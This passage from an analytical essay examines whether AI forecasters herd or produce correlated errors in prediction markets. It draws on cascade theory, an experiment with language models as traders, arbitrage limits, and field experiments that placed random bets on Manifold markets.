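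These comparisons are good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but not that it makes models from different companies more alike. A model that always gave the same answer would have a correlation of 1 with its copies, however much it differed from other models. Randomness in the answers also has a large effect. The correlation between Llama copies was 0.85 at a low randomness setting and 0.54 at a higher one, with similar accuracy. Preference training also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so less correlated copies would not necessarily make a better market.

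The experiment also differs from real forecasting because it used small models and questions whose answers were already known. Questions about misconceptions may overstate how often models fail together in general. But the agents' shared errors on trivia were failures of knowledge or judgment, whereas in forecasting, unpredictable events can also raise the correlation between errors.

### Three models picking stocks

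Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. A "buy" was correct if the share price was higher about a month later. In the 177 cases where all three models made a call and the result was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote of the models was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

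The correlation is so high mainly because the models almost always gave the same advice. More than 95% of the three-way calls were unanimous buys, and models that all recommend buying the same stock will be right or wrong together, whatever their reasons. The sample also leaves out cases where any model answered "hold", which probably removes a lot of disagreement. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, but very few of those sell recommendations appear in the three-way sample.

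The unanimous buy recommendations could still contribute to the feedback loop. Investors who followed any of the three models would usually have bought the same shares, even without seeing one another's advice. If another AI system took the resulting price rise as a sign that investors had found good news, it would be treating the models' shared tendency to recommend buying as evidence.

### What a mixed group can add

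Models from different families still make less similar errors than copies of one model do. When Begin and colleagues tested four small models separately, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula, ten copies would be equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to 2.2.

Adding a less accurate forecaster to an average can help more than adding a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the forecasters already included. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also makes this point. Suppose a forecaster typically misses by 10 points. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate forecaster reduces the typical miss to 9.5 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them with those of a forecaster that typically misses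 by 14 points, but whose errors are independent of the first's, reduces it to 8.6.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic compared AI models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. They gave each model news research before it answered. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while xAI's Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

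Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it lowered the best possible team score the most, by about 1.7 points. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams using the same questions they scored them on, and gave no margins of error, so another set of questions could produce a different ranking.

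In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had fifteen models forecast questions from the play-money market Manifold without searching the web. Douven used results from 160 older questions to set each model's weight, then tested the weights on 94 questions that had resolved after every model's training data ended. A simple average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313. A weighted combination scored 0.241 and a small neural network scored 0.264, both better than any single model.

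The weighted combination gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with those of the rest, and a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. This can work because subtracting one model's forecast from another's removes the errors they share. If two models both overestimate a probability by 25 percentage points, that bias cancels out in the difference between their forecasts, which may still help predict the event.

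The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both the simple average and the neural network. Most of the weighted combination's gain could have come from moving overconfident forecasts towards 50%. How well the methods ranked the questions is better evidence, since moving every forecast closer to 50% would not change their order. The simple average ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 50% of the time, no better than chance. The weighted combination did so 63% of the time and the neural network 66%. Douven's models apparently contained some useful information that the simple average lost, though 94 questions are too few to say how much.

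Forecasts from different AI models become less independent when all the models use the same market price. Suppose ten models each typically miss by 20 points, with an error correlation of 0.4, and the market price also typically misses by 20 points, independently of them. If each model moves its forecast halfway to the price, the correlation between their errors rises to 0.7, and the effective number of independent models falls from 2.2 to 1.4. The typical miss of their average forecast still falls from 14 points to 12, because the price adds information. But half of any error in the price now passes into that average, regardless of the number of models.

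## Information cascades and herding

In an information cascade, each forecaster rationally follows the earlier forecasts whatever its own evidence, so later forecasts add no information. An AI forecaster that moves only halfway to the market price is not in a cascade, because its forecast still reveals some of its own evidence. Herding is the wider term for moving towards what others say or do, rationally or not. Models can also agree because they learned from the same text, which economists call spurious herding. This is neither a cascade nor true herding, since it would happen even if no model could see another's forecast.

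### How two answers can silence a third

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not why. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar theory the same year.

Suppose forecasters take turns saying whether the Fed will raise rates, and the chances are even to begin with. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's. Each hears all the earlier answers and wants only to be right.

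Ana goes first and says yes, because her evidence points that way. Ben can infer what her evidence was. He says yes if his own evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two pieces then cancel out. Cleo then hears two yeses. The chance of hearing them is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595, if a rise is coming, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195, if it isn't, so the two answers favour a rise by about 3 to 1. If Cleo's own evidence points to no, it favours no by only 7 to 3, and the combined probability of a rise is still 57%, so she says yes whatever her evidence.

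The next forecaster, Dev, knows that Cleo would have said yes in any case, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he says yes too, as does everyone after him. A thousand yeses then contain no more evidence than the first two, which support a probability of 75%.

The chance of ending in a wrong cascade follows from the same numbers. Whichever outcome is coming, the first two answers are both right with probability 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.195. With the remaining probability, 0.21, they disagree. Their evidence then cancels out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

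0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%

A forecaster working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and hearing earlier answers, however many, prevents less than a fifth of those errors. If people showed one another their evidence instead, the majority of 25 pieces would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the majority of 101 pieces less than once in 50,000. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun is about 4% after four people and 0.04% after ten. If the first two people happen to have evidence for yes, a cascade on yes can therefore form even when most of the group's evidence points to no.

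People who trust their own evidence slightly too much would make the group more accurate. Suppose Ben always follows his own evidence when it conflicts with Ana's, instead of tossing a coin. Two matching answers then always come from two matching pieces of evidence, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or 16%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses a similar case to show that one person's overconfidence can help everyone who comes later.

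A slightly better forecaster can make a group less accurate. If Ana answers first and everyone knows that her evidence is slightly better than theirs, right 71% of the time, then Ben and everyone after him will follow her even when their own evidence disagrees. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when all forecasters are equally good. A slightly more accurate AI forecaster could have this effect if it published first and people answered only yes or no. If it answered later, others would already have revealed some of their evidence. The survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the influence of the senior judges.

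Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that after a hundred yeses the Fed publishes a statement that points to no and is only as reliable as one forecaster's evidence. For a rational reader, the probability of a rise drops from 75% to 57%, and a forecaster whose private evidence also points to no will now say no. A reader who treated each yes as independent evidence would still be almost certain of a rise.

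### Can a published probability hide evidence?

AI forecasters usually publish probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or no. If Ana publishes 70% and Ben, who has evidence against the event, then publishes 50%, Cleo can work out what both of them knew. If everyone reports an exact probability and readers know how each person reached it, no cascade can start, and the latest forecast reflects all the evidence so far.

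The economist In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that the risk of a wrong cascade depends heavily on how finely graded the available answers are. If people can choose only from separate options, a wrong cascade is always possible. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with people who want to minimise their squared error, as forecasters do under the Brier score. Suppose again that evidence is right 70% of the time, but the only permitted forecasts are 0, 50 and 100%. Following the evidence to 0 or 100% gives an expected squared error of 0.30, while answering 50% gives 0.25. Ana therefore answers 50% whatever her evidence, and so does everyone after her. If 25% and 75% are also allowed, the typical error of the eventual consensus falls from 50 percentage points to less than 20.

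The scale must be much finer when evidence is weak. According to the survey, when each person's evidence is right only 51% of the time, 49 evenly spaced options, about two points apart, produce no better result than three options.

An AI forecaster that rounds its answers could hide evidence in this way. Suppose the published consensus is 70% and a series of AI forecasters each find a different article that should move the forecast to 72%. If they all round to the nearest five points, each publishes 70%. A forecaster whose article supported 68% would also publish 70%, so readers can't tell which way the evidence points. Ten independent articles that each support 72% would together support 86%, but the published forecast would stay at 70%. A single article that justified 73% would change it, because the forecaster that found the article would round up to 75%. Rounding therefore does the most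 harm when evidence arrives in many small pieces.

News stories can round forecasts much more coarsely than any forecasting system does. "Traders expect a rise" could describe a price of 55% or 95%, so the yes-or-no model applies again to a forecaster that reads only that sentence.

Shading a forecast towards the consensus hides less of a system's own evidence if readers know the formula. Suppose a system works in log-odds and gives a weight of 0.8 to a 70% consensus and 0.2 to its own evidence. If it publishes 72%, a reader can calculate that its own evidence supported about 79%, or between 77 and 81% if the published figure was rounded to a whole percentage. But if the system rounds to the nearest five points after shading, it publishes 70%, and its own evidence could have supported anything from 57 to 81%. A reader who doesn't know the weight can't calculate either range.

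If the consensus were 70%, a system that copied it outright would publish 70% whatever evidence it found. Copying suppresses evidence only if the system has some, and the ForecastBench models that copied the price they were shown had read no news.

Copying becomes more attractive when evidence costs money. Suppose that Ana has answered yes and Ben must pay for evidence that is as reliable as hers. If the evidence agreed with her answer, he would say yes, and if it disagreed, he would have no reason to prefer either answer. He can do as well by copying her, so he won't pay anything for the evidence, and neither will anyone after him. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly reports that when people give finely graded answers, some keep gathering evidence indefinitely only if a little of it costs almost nothing.

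An AI forecaster uses searches and computing time to gather evidence. Search improved the forecasts of Bridgewater's system even when the system could see the market price, but the gain should shrink as prices become more accurate. An operator could then reasonably turn search off to save money, and the market price would lose a source of new information.

Banerjee's model is an exception to the rule that graded answers prevent cascades. People in it can choose any point on a line, but they still copy one another because only the exact right answer earns a reward. Someone who moves even slightly away from an earlier person's choice earns nothing if that choice was right. Ordinary probability forecasting is different because the Brier score gives nearly full credit for a near miss. A leaderboard that counted only whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50% would remove that protection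 against copying.

### Very strong evidence and slow learning

Cleo ignored her own evidence because it was only 7 to 3 against a rise, and the earlier answers favoured one by 3 to 1. Had her evidence been 10 to 1 against, she would have said no. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that a group can stay wrong for ever if there is a limit to how strong anyone's evidence can be. If there is no limit, the group eventually settles on the right answer, because someone will occasionally have evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier answers.

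An AI forecaster's design can limit how much its published forecast reflects its evidence. Suppose a system never publishes a forecast more than ten points from the market price, and the market is at 70%. If the system finds an official document that settles the question as yes, it publishes 80%, just as it would after finding a moderately good article. This limit is sensible on most questions, since models rarely improve on a confident market. But when the system finds evidence that would break a cascade, its forecast understates the strength of that evidence.

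A crowd median can have a similar effect. The survey describes a model by Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner in which contradicting earlier choices can be a sign that a person is well informed. If two tourists choose a restaurant and a third person walks past it, that person may be a local who knows the food is bad. A single dissenting forecast barely moves a median, so a reader who sees only the median would miss the warning.

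Even when evidence is strong and forecasts are exact, learning can become extremely slow. Xavier Vives showed this in 1993 for people who learn from a noisy public number. Call the precision of that number P, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. Suppose that each forecaster's private evidence has a precision of 1. The best weight to put on it is 1/(1 + P), which falls as the public number improves. In each round, many forecasters act and their individual errors cancel, but random trading adds noise of a fixed size. If that noise also has a precision of 1, the round adds

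1/(1 + P)²

to the precision of the public number. When P is 1, a round adds 0.25. When P is 9, it adds 0.01. Over many rounds, P grows with the cube root of their number, so halving the typical error, which requires four times the precision, takes 64 times as many rounds. If forecasters always gave their own evidence full weight, it would take four times as many.

This differs from the averaging model of repeated evidence, in which AI forecasters gave the aggregate a fixed weight. Here they give it more weight as it becomes more accurate. That is sensible for each forecaster, but it means their forecasts add less new information for the next round. In practice, slow learning may be indistinguishable from a cascade. If a price hasn't moved for a month, forecasters may have found nothing new, or they may be giving almost no weight to what they find.

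### A price that adjusts to trades

In the cascade model, the reward for saying yes doesn't depend on how many others have already said yes, whereas in a market the price rises as others buy. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that this price increase can prevent herding altogether.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can trade an asset that will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, and everyone knows that each trader has evidence that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. Ana buys, which reveals her evidence, and the price rises to 70. Ben buys, and it rises to 84. If Cleo's evidence points to 0, it cancels out one of the earlier traders' evidence, and the asset is worth 70 to her. In the cascade model she would have followed the others, but here she can profit by selling at 84. Because the price already includes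 what earlier trades revealed, each trader buys or sells based on their own evidence, and every trade reveals new information.

The result changes when the market is unsure whether traders know anything. Suppose there is a 15% chance that news has arrived. If it has, the asset is worth 100 or 0 and 95% of traders have evidence. If it hasn't, the asset stays at 50 and everyone trades at random. The market maker, who sets the price, must allow for the chance that there is no news, so two purchases raise the price only to 58. A trader with evidence knows that news has arrived and that the first two buyers probably had evidence too. Even if this trader's own evidence points to 0, they still value the asset at about 69, so they herd by buying at 58 because they expect a profit.

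This herding is temporary. If later traders realise that these purchases reveal nothing, the asset remains worth 69 to anyone with contrary evidence, while the price keeps rising. After three more purchases, the price exceeds 69, and a trader with contrary evidence will sell. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market discounts the herd's purchases. They found serious short-run mispricing only after also adding uncertainty about the quality of traders' information.

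Traders who don't know how much of a price repeats AI forecasts seem to face this last kind of uncertainty, though this is an inference, since the theory does not mention AI. Suppose that three AI forecasters buy a contract, and each one's evidence is right 70% of the time. If they found their evidence independently, the right probability is 93%. If all three ran the same model on the same article, it is 70%. Suppose also that a reader initially thinks these two cases equally likely. Copies would always make matching trades, while independent forecasters would do so only 37% of the time. Seeing three matching trades therefore raises the probability of copying to 73%, and the right forecast is 76%. If traders assumed the forecasters were independent, they would price the contract 17 points too high.

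Suspecting too much copying also causes errors. The economist Aislinn Bohren studied a group in which some people see earlier choices, others don't, and nobody can tell who is who. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, if people estimate roughly correctly how many others see earlier choices, the independent choices eventually correct a wrong cascade. People who underestimate that number can become certain of the wrong answer, while people who overestimate it dismiss real agreement as copying and never settle on an answer. By analogy, someone who reads a market price needs a reasonable estimate of how many of the forecasters behind it had read the price themselves.

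### Laboratory tests on people

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the cascade model into a laboratory game in 1997. One urn contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another contained one "a" and two "b"s. The experimenters secretly chose an urn, and participants took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 runs, including some on the wrong urn. Neill's *Cascade Effects* treats the experiment as a clear case of people following others for information, because each guess is objectively right or wrong and earlier guesses help participants get it right.

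The survey cites an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which even professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own evidence. But Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, reviews experiments in which prices can move and concludes that flexible prices tend to stop traders from herding, as the theory predicts.

In a 2009 study, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions of the trading model with 32 professionals at financial institutions in London. The traders worked in groups of eight. Before each trade, they saw the price and all earlier trades, and said what they would do if they received a white signal and what they would do if they received a blue one. A white signal meant that the asset was probably worth 100, and a blue signal meant that it was probably worth 0. Each signal was right 70%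 of the time. A trader who planned to buy in either case was ignoring the signal. Cipriani and Guarino counted this as herding if most earlier trades had also been purchases.

The professionals followed their signals in about half of all decisions. When everyone knew that news had arrived, herding was never profitable, and they herded in about 5% of decisions. When news was uncertain, herding was the most profitable choice in 39.5% of decisions, but they herded in only about 6%, and a third of that herding was in situations where it wasn't profitable. The theory correctly predicted that herding would be rare when prices adjust fully, but greatly overestimated how often people would herd when it was profitable.

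### Language models in the same market

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave this trading task to four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran four sessions of eight rounds in each version of the market. Each trader was a separate AI agent that received instructions like those the professionals had received, the current price, the earlier trades and a record of its own past decisions and reasons.

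The table compares the models' average decisions with those of the professionals.

| Share of decisions | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, didn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Made the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
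| *of which with the crowd (herding)* | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| *of which against the crowd* | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Didn't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Traded against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The split between trading with and against the crowd is less certain for people than for the models, because Hansen and Lee had to estimate the human split by simulation from published summaries. The models also varied widely around their average, although none of the four ever herded. When news was certain, Llama followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%.

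The models avoided herding largely because they ignored what other traders had done. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. In one round with uncertain news, four purchases and one sale had taken the price to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to sell if its signal was blue, because it would then value the asset at 30. Given the earlier trades, the asset's expected value was 83 even after a blue signal, so selling at 62 would have lost money on average.

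The same mistake explains why models sometimes traded against the crowd. If the price falls to 16 after a series of sales, a model that doesn't account for the evidence behind the fall will value the asset at 30 or 70, depending on its signal, and buy in either case.

A third version of the experiment is closest to the original cascade model because the price stayed at 50 throughout. Herding would have been the best choice in about a third of decisions, yet the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. This extreme overconfidence reduces the models' profits but, as in the earlier example, helps other traders, who can infer each model's signal from its trade.

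This reluctance to herd depended on the instructions. After Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions with uncertain news, up from none, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A firm that uses language models for trading would probably give them similar instructions or training, so the original result is weak evidence of how such a system would behave.

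The reported profits may be too high, though. The paper's formula for the asset's value appears to treat every purchase as evidence, including purchases by traders who were herding. The formula is accurate when models always follow their signals, but it double counts evidence once they herd. The double counting would also help explain why the share of decisions in which herding counted as optimal rose from 37% to 82%.

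Small changes in presentation also affected what the models did. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed both signals in 98.5% of decisions. With the colours reversed, they followed both signals in 50.8% of decisions, traded against both in 25% and herded in about 9%. The information was the same in both cases, so the models were not simply doing the calculation that the task required.

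Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI in trading could lead to fewer bubbles. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, didn't copy other traders when they had a clear private signal with a stated accuracy. It wasn't designed to test for shared errors, because the computer gave each trader a separate signal.

A model could easily ignore the market price in the trading task yet copy it on ForecastBench, where GPT-4.5's forecasts were close to market prices. On ForecastBench, the model had to estimate a probability, and the price was an obvious answer. In the trading task, it had to judge whether the price was too high or too low, and the prompt gave it another number to work from, the signal's 70% accuracy.

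Newer work on groups of models is less reassuring. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines systems in which each model's decision becomes an input for the others. It points out that social influence can cause a cascade only if the models' choices also feed back into a public signal that later models see. Whether the group then recovers from a mistake depends on how strongly that signal influences the models compared with their own judgment. A running count of other models' answers is closer to a crowd forecast than to the price in Hansen and Lee's market, because agreeing with an answer doesn't become more expensive as the answer becomes more popular. More capable models might not solve the problem, because the people in the original cascade model reason perfectly and still end up in wrong cascades.

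### Herding to protect a reputation

A forecaster can also follow the crowd to protect their reputation. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model, as the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues summarises it, a manager may imitate an earlier manager to seem more able. An analyst who makes the same mistake as everyone else can blame bad luck, while one who makes a different mistake looks incompetent.

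A simple formula shows how this distorts a forecast. Suppose that a forecaster's evidence supports a probability p, the consensus is c, and the forecaster publishes q. Accuracy alone gives an expected penalty of (q − p)² on top of the error that nobody can avoid. If standing apart from the consensus brings a further penalty of k(q − c)², the total is smallest at

q = (p + kc) / (1 + k)

If the evidence supports 40%, the consensus is 70% and k is 0.5, the forecaster publishes 50%. This worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so detecting it would take a long record. The forecast that enters the consensus is ten points closer to it than the evidence justifies.

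An AI forecaster can herd without any concern for its reputation, because its developers choose which version to release. If customers complain more about a lone mistake than a shared one, developers have a reason to prefer versions that stay near the consensus. Benchmarks can create the same incentive, as ForecastBench did when it scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. A contest with a single prize creates the opposite incentive, since a forecaster that matches the consensus has little chance of finishing first.

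Neill distinguishes these reputational cascades from informational ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue in their 1992 paper that an informational cascade can collapse after a small piece of public news, but that penalties for deviating produce conformity that small shocks can't break. A forecaster who privately thinks the consensus is wrong may keep repeating it until enough others have moved away from it. Anonymous forecasts would help distinguish the two kinds of cascade, because anonymity removes the penalty for disagreeing without giving anyone new information about the event.

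## Whether trading for profit corrects a distorted price

If AI forecasters push a market's odds away from what the evidence supports, anyone who notices can make money by betting the other way, and each of those bets moves the price back. This is the best reason to doubt that such a distortion could last in a market. A few traders with better information and enough money are sufficient to correct it.

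Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens costs 70 cents, but the event's true chance is 55%. The opposite contract costs 30 cents and pays a dollar 45% of the time, so a buyer expects to make 15 cents on each, a return of 50%. Traders have reason to keep buying until the opposite contract costs 45 cents, which brings the market's implied probability of the event back to 55%.

With a fee of 2 cents a contract (an assumed figure), traders would stop buying at 43 cents, leaving the odds at 57%. Waiting six months would cost even less, under a cent on 30 cents that could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Fees and waiting can keep traders from correcting a small error, but not one of 15 points.

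A large pricing error can persist in a thin market because correcting it earns little. If only 1,000 of the opposite contracts are on offer, spread evenly between 30 and 45 cents, and each is worth 45 cents, buying them all brings an expected profit of $75. A trader who needs a day of research to find the error may not bother.

The trader also has to trust that research over the price. On the busy markets that Alur and colleagues tested, the best mixture was one third the AI's forecast and two thirds the price. A trader who used the same weights here would estimate 65% instead of 55%, and would expect to make 5 cents on the first contract, or 3 cents after the fee.

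Waiting matters much more for near-certain contracts, which tie up a lot of money for a small gain. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a bet against his return cost about 96 cents. A buyer would have earned 4.2% for locking money up for most of a year, so the price was compatible with near certainty that he would not return. But an AI forecaster could easily have read it as a 4% chance that he would.

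Among Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the price understated the actual success rate by about 3 more percentage points for every six months left until settlement. Adjusting for a yearly return of 3 to 7% on locked-up money removed 48 to 88% of this pattern. The range is wide because nobody can directly observe how much of a discount reflects waiting rather than real doubt.

Overconfident prices are much cheaper to bet against than underconfident ones. If an echo has pushed a price to 97% when the evidence supports 90%, the opposite contract costs 3 cents and is worth 10. A market should therefore be better at correcting this kind of echo than one that keeps a near-certain event at 95%.

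### Why some error has to remain

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that prices can't contain all available information if information costs money. If prices did, a trader could learn everything by looking at the price, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would contain no information, and the first person to do some could make a large profit. In their model, the share of traders who do research settles where the extra profit from research just covers its cost. That profit comes from the error that remains in the price.

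In the thin market above, the profit from correcting an error grows with the square of the error, because a larger error means more contracts to buy and a larger profit on each. Research that costs $75 is profitable only when the error is more than 15 points. In a market with a hundred times as many contracts on offer at each price, the same research is profitable when the error is more than 1.5 points.

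AI makes research cheaper, which should make prices more accurate. If an AI forecaster could do the same research for $12, errors above 6 points would be worth correcting even in the thin market. But AI also makes it easier to learn from other people's research, which can make that research less profitable. Suppose a researcher buys the first 200 of the 1,000 opposite contracts, moving the odds from 70% to 67%. If AI forecasters immediately infer that someone has found bad news and buy the other 800, the researcher makes $27 instead of $75, which is too little to cover research that cost $50.

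An AI forecaster that repeats the price has no reason to trade and does no direct harm to the market. It does harm indirectly if so many users rely on such forecasts that few people pay for original research. Traders who quickly copy others' trades also take a risk, because the trade they copy may have come from an AI forecaster that misread an old article. Grossman and Stiglitz found that this kind of noise protects researchers by hiding their trades and giving them mistaken traders to profit from.

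Markets outside sport and a few famous questions often have little trading. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. Among markets on economic news such as recessions and inflation, the median market had only $13,000 of trading by the end of 2025, and 85% of the money went to markets on US interest rates. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but the analysis found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Trading volume alone is therefore not a reliable sign that researchers have checked a price, because a few people betting heavily on an entertaining question can produce a large volume without doing any research.

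### Random bets on Manifold

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether traders undo a mistaken bet. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it fell by five, and made no bets in the third. Their bets contained no information, so if prices reflected only the evidence, the gap between the first two groups should have closed.

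| Time after the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day estimate is the least precise, and the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 8 points. Even so, more than half of the effect of a meaningless bet probably remained after two months. Bots that look for mispriced markets already did much of the trading on Manifold, so automated trading did not guarantee a correction.

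These markets were very small, however. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move by five points. Users could convert those units only into charitable donations, with 200 units worth $2. In a market near 50%, a trader who completely reversed a bet of that size would have gained about 10 cents for charity. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that errors will survive when the reward for correcting them is so small.

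Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the change in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They reversed 51% in markets with above-median trading over the previous day, against 19% elsewhere. Where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, traders reversed 47%, against 23% where it had none, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). An outside estimate gives traders a reason to think the price has moved too far, but it would be less useful if the forecasters had seen the market price first.

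Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, which cost $15.72 on average. The gap again narrowed but remained visible on all six days for which they had complete data. Among markets with recent trading, the recovery was 43%, compared with 51% in the main experiment, so real money made no obvious difference.

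It isn't clear how the result extends to a market with millions of dollars in it. More traders would be watching, and correcting an error would pay much more. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a five-point move would cost more to reverse, and other traders might assume that anyone who spent enough to move the price knew something they didn't.

Earlier field experiments found faster corrections. In 1998 Colin Camerer reported placing large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later, before the race. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election and also found no lasting effect. But Camerer cancelled his bets, while those on Manifold stayed in place. Racegoers may also agree more closely than Manifold traders on what the odds should be,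 because they have seen many similar races. Rhode and Strumpf's two related markets were too few to detect a small effect lasting weeks.

### Can manipulators make prices more accurate?

Trying to distort a price may make it more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price near a particular target. The other traders know that this manipulator exists but don't know the target.

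The manipulator's average target has no effect on the price, because other traders allow for it. If they know that someone typically pushes the price up by five points, they treat 75% as 70%. But they can't allow for the unpredictable part of the push. If it is sometimes zero and sometimes ten points, their corrected figure of 70% will be five points too low or too high, and anyone who finds out which can profit. This research becomes more profitable as the manipulator becomes less predictable. In the model, this can attract enough research to make the price more accurate than it would have been without manipulation. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, the extra research exactly offsets the extra noise that attracts it.

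*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes a laboratory experiment in which outsiders forecast the value of an asset from its market price alone. The prices made their forecasts much better. The researchers then gave some traders a reason to mislead the outsiders, and those traders tried to manipulate the price. Hanson says in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that two laboratory experiments confirmed the theory's predictions.

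The Manifold results don't refute Hanson and Oprea's theory, since nobody on Manifold had reason to expect random bets. But AI forecasters repeating one another are more like those bets than like a known manipulator, because traders don't know how much of a price comes from the repetition and so can't subtract its average effect. The theory also relies on other traders having information that the manipulator lacks. If the traders who would normally correct the price consult the same models, they may share the error and fail to notice it.

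### A market whose traders follow the price

The January 2026 simulation by Smart and colleagues shows how much independent information a correction needs. In each round, traders receive noisy evidence about an election and update their valuation of the contract:

new valuation = (1 − h) × [(1 − s) × new evidence + s × old valuation] + h × price

Here h is how closely a trader follows the price, and s is how strongly the trader holds to an old view. The price then moves towards an average of the traders' valuations that gives richer traders more weight.

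An error caused by a temporary shock eventually dies away if the average of h + (1 − h)s, weighted by traders' money, is less than 1. Traders give the remaining weight, (1 − h)(1 − s), to new evidence, so this condition holds as long as someone with money gives new evidence any weight. The error persists only if every trader with money either copies the price completely or never changes their mind.

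But "eventually" can mean a long time. The table gives solutions to their equations for s = 0.3, their usual value, assuming the price moves a tenth of the way to the average valuation each round.

| Weight on the price (h) | Rounds for an error to halve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 105 |
| 1 | never |

These figures come from a simplified version of the model. In the full simulations, moderate herding slowed the recovery less, while complete herding made the price unstable. A long recovery matters less if the contract has years to run than if the event is next week.

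A trader who stays wrong causes a permanent error in the price. If no one follows the price, the error equals the trader's share of the market's money multiplied by the trader's error. Someone who has 30% of the money and overestimates the chance by 20 points keeps the price 6 points too high. If the other traders base half of their estimates on the price, the same equations give an error of about 10 points. Many small traders who all rely on one mistaken AI model would have the same effect as one rich trader.

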